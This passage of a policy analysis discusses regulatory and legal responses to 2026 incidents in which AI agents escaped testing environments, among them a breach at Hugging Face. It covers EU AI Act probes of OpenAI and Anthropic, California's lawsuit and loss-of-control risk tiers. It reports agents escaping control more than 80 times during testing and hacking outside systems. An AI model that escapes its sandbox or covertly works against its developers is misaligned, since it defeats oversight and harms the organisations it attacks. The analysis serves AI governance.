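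OpenAI's choice of the Frontier Governance Framework as its legal document could also weaken the Preparedness Framework's older promise about halting development. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics argued that SB 53 had made the Preparedness Framework binding. OpenAI could now reply that only the Frontier Governance Framework is binding under the act, and that it has no rule about halting development. This reply would have weaknesses. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, and SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

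### The European Commission's investigations

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the breach. It can demand technical documents and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying a Euronews report, says the Commission had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. The replies arrived on 24 November.

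Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission now plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company or found that either broke the law.

### Whether the research exemption covers internal tests

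The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore argue that it doesn't apply to these incidents, which happened during internal tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

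Applying the law only after a model has escaped would give the Commission a case, but it fits poorly with a duty to assess risk. The duty would begin too late for an assessment to prevent the escape, and a developer with an equally dangerous model whose sandbox happened to hold would have no duty to assess it.

Bloomberg's sources suggest another theory, that the escapes could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory makes more sense as safety policy. The Code supports it, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. KultureGeek also notes that Article 55 of the Act requires providers of high-risk general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks arising from their development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes, so the companies would still have a serious defence.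 If they won, EU law would do little to regulate the stage at which the summer's worst incidents happened.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and that this made the Hugging Face breach "entirely foreseeable".

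California is suing OpenAI on two claims, neither of which depends on a new AI law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, one is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance. The article mentions no claim under SB 53. The state also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks.

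Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The other remedies could matter much more. California wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

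OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri also pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards. His point about other labs is fair, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate. No court has yet ruled on the allegation that they were inadequate.

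Bonta may have chosen older laws because they suit the facts better. To use SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a loosely worded framework, misled the public about it or failed to report an incident that meets a narrow definition. To prove a nuisance or an unfair practice, the state can argue directly that the testing was unsafe and point to what the agents did, without needing an agreed measure of misalignment.

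### Measurement or paperwork

When the EU published the Code in July 2025, an article in AI Frontiers argued that it would probably push developers towards safer practices. OpenAI's record partly supports this. For more than a year, its Preparedness Framework had no thresholds for most aspects of loss of control. OpenAI then set out tiers for the risk in a document that it said was for legal compliance. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers also gives developers a reason to create tests, which OpenAI's 2025 criteria did not.

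xAI's experience points the other way. When it added a proper definition of loss of control to its framework in June 2026, it also dropped its numerical limit for lying. A company can therefore improve its legal language while making its commitments harder to check.

Some of the most useful measurement also had origins outside the Code. Before the Code was final, Anthropic was publishing alignment assessments and Google was testing for stealth. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI linked the work to a White House accord in which it had promised independent assessments.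 The Code asks for outside evaluation, so it may have contributed to the agreement, but political pressure after the breach seems the more immediate cause.

OpenAI published its new tiers six weeks before the breach, and they did not prevent it. This is only weak evidence against legal duties, because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules and OpenAI's framework focused mainly on released models. But the breach shows that a company can have a formal account of loss of control and still fail to act on warning signs.

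Of the law's requirements, measurable tiers are the hardest to meet with current science. Until better tests exist, companies will probably try to meet this requirement with phrases like "reliably evade detection", and the main question is whether the Commission will accept them. Other duties need no new science. A company can report an intrusion within five days, describe its internal testing truthfully and tell a regulator which agents it has lost control of, even if it cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The Code also requires each signatory to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold. After an incident, the Commission can check whether one of those conditions had occurred and whether the company had updated its case.
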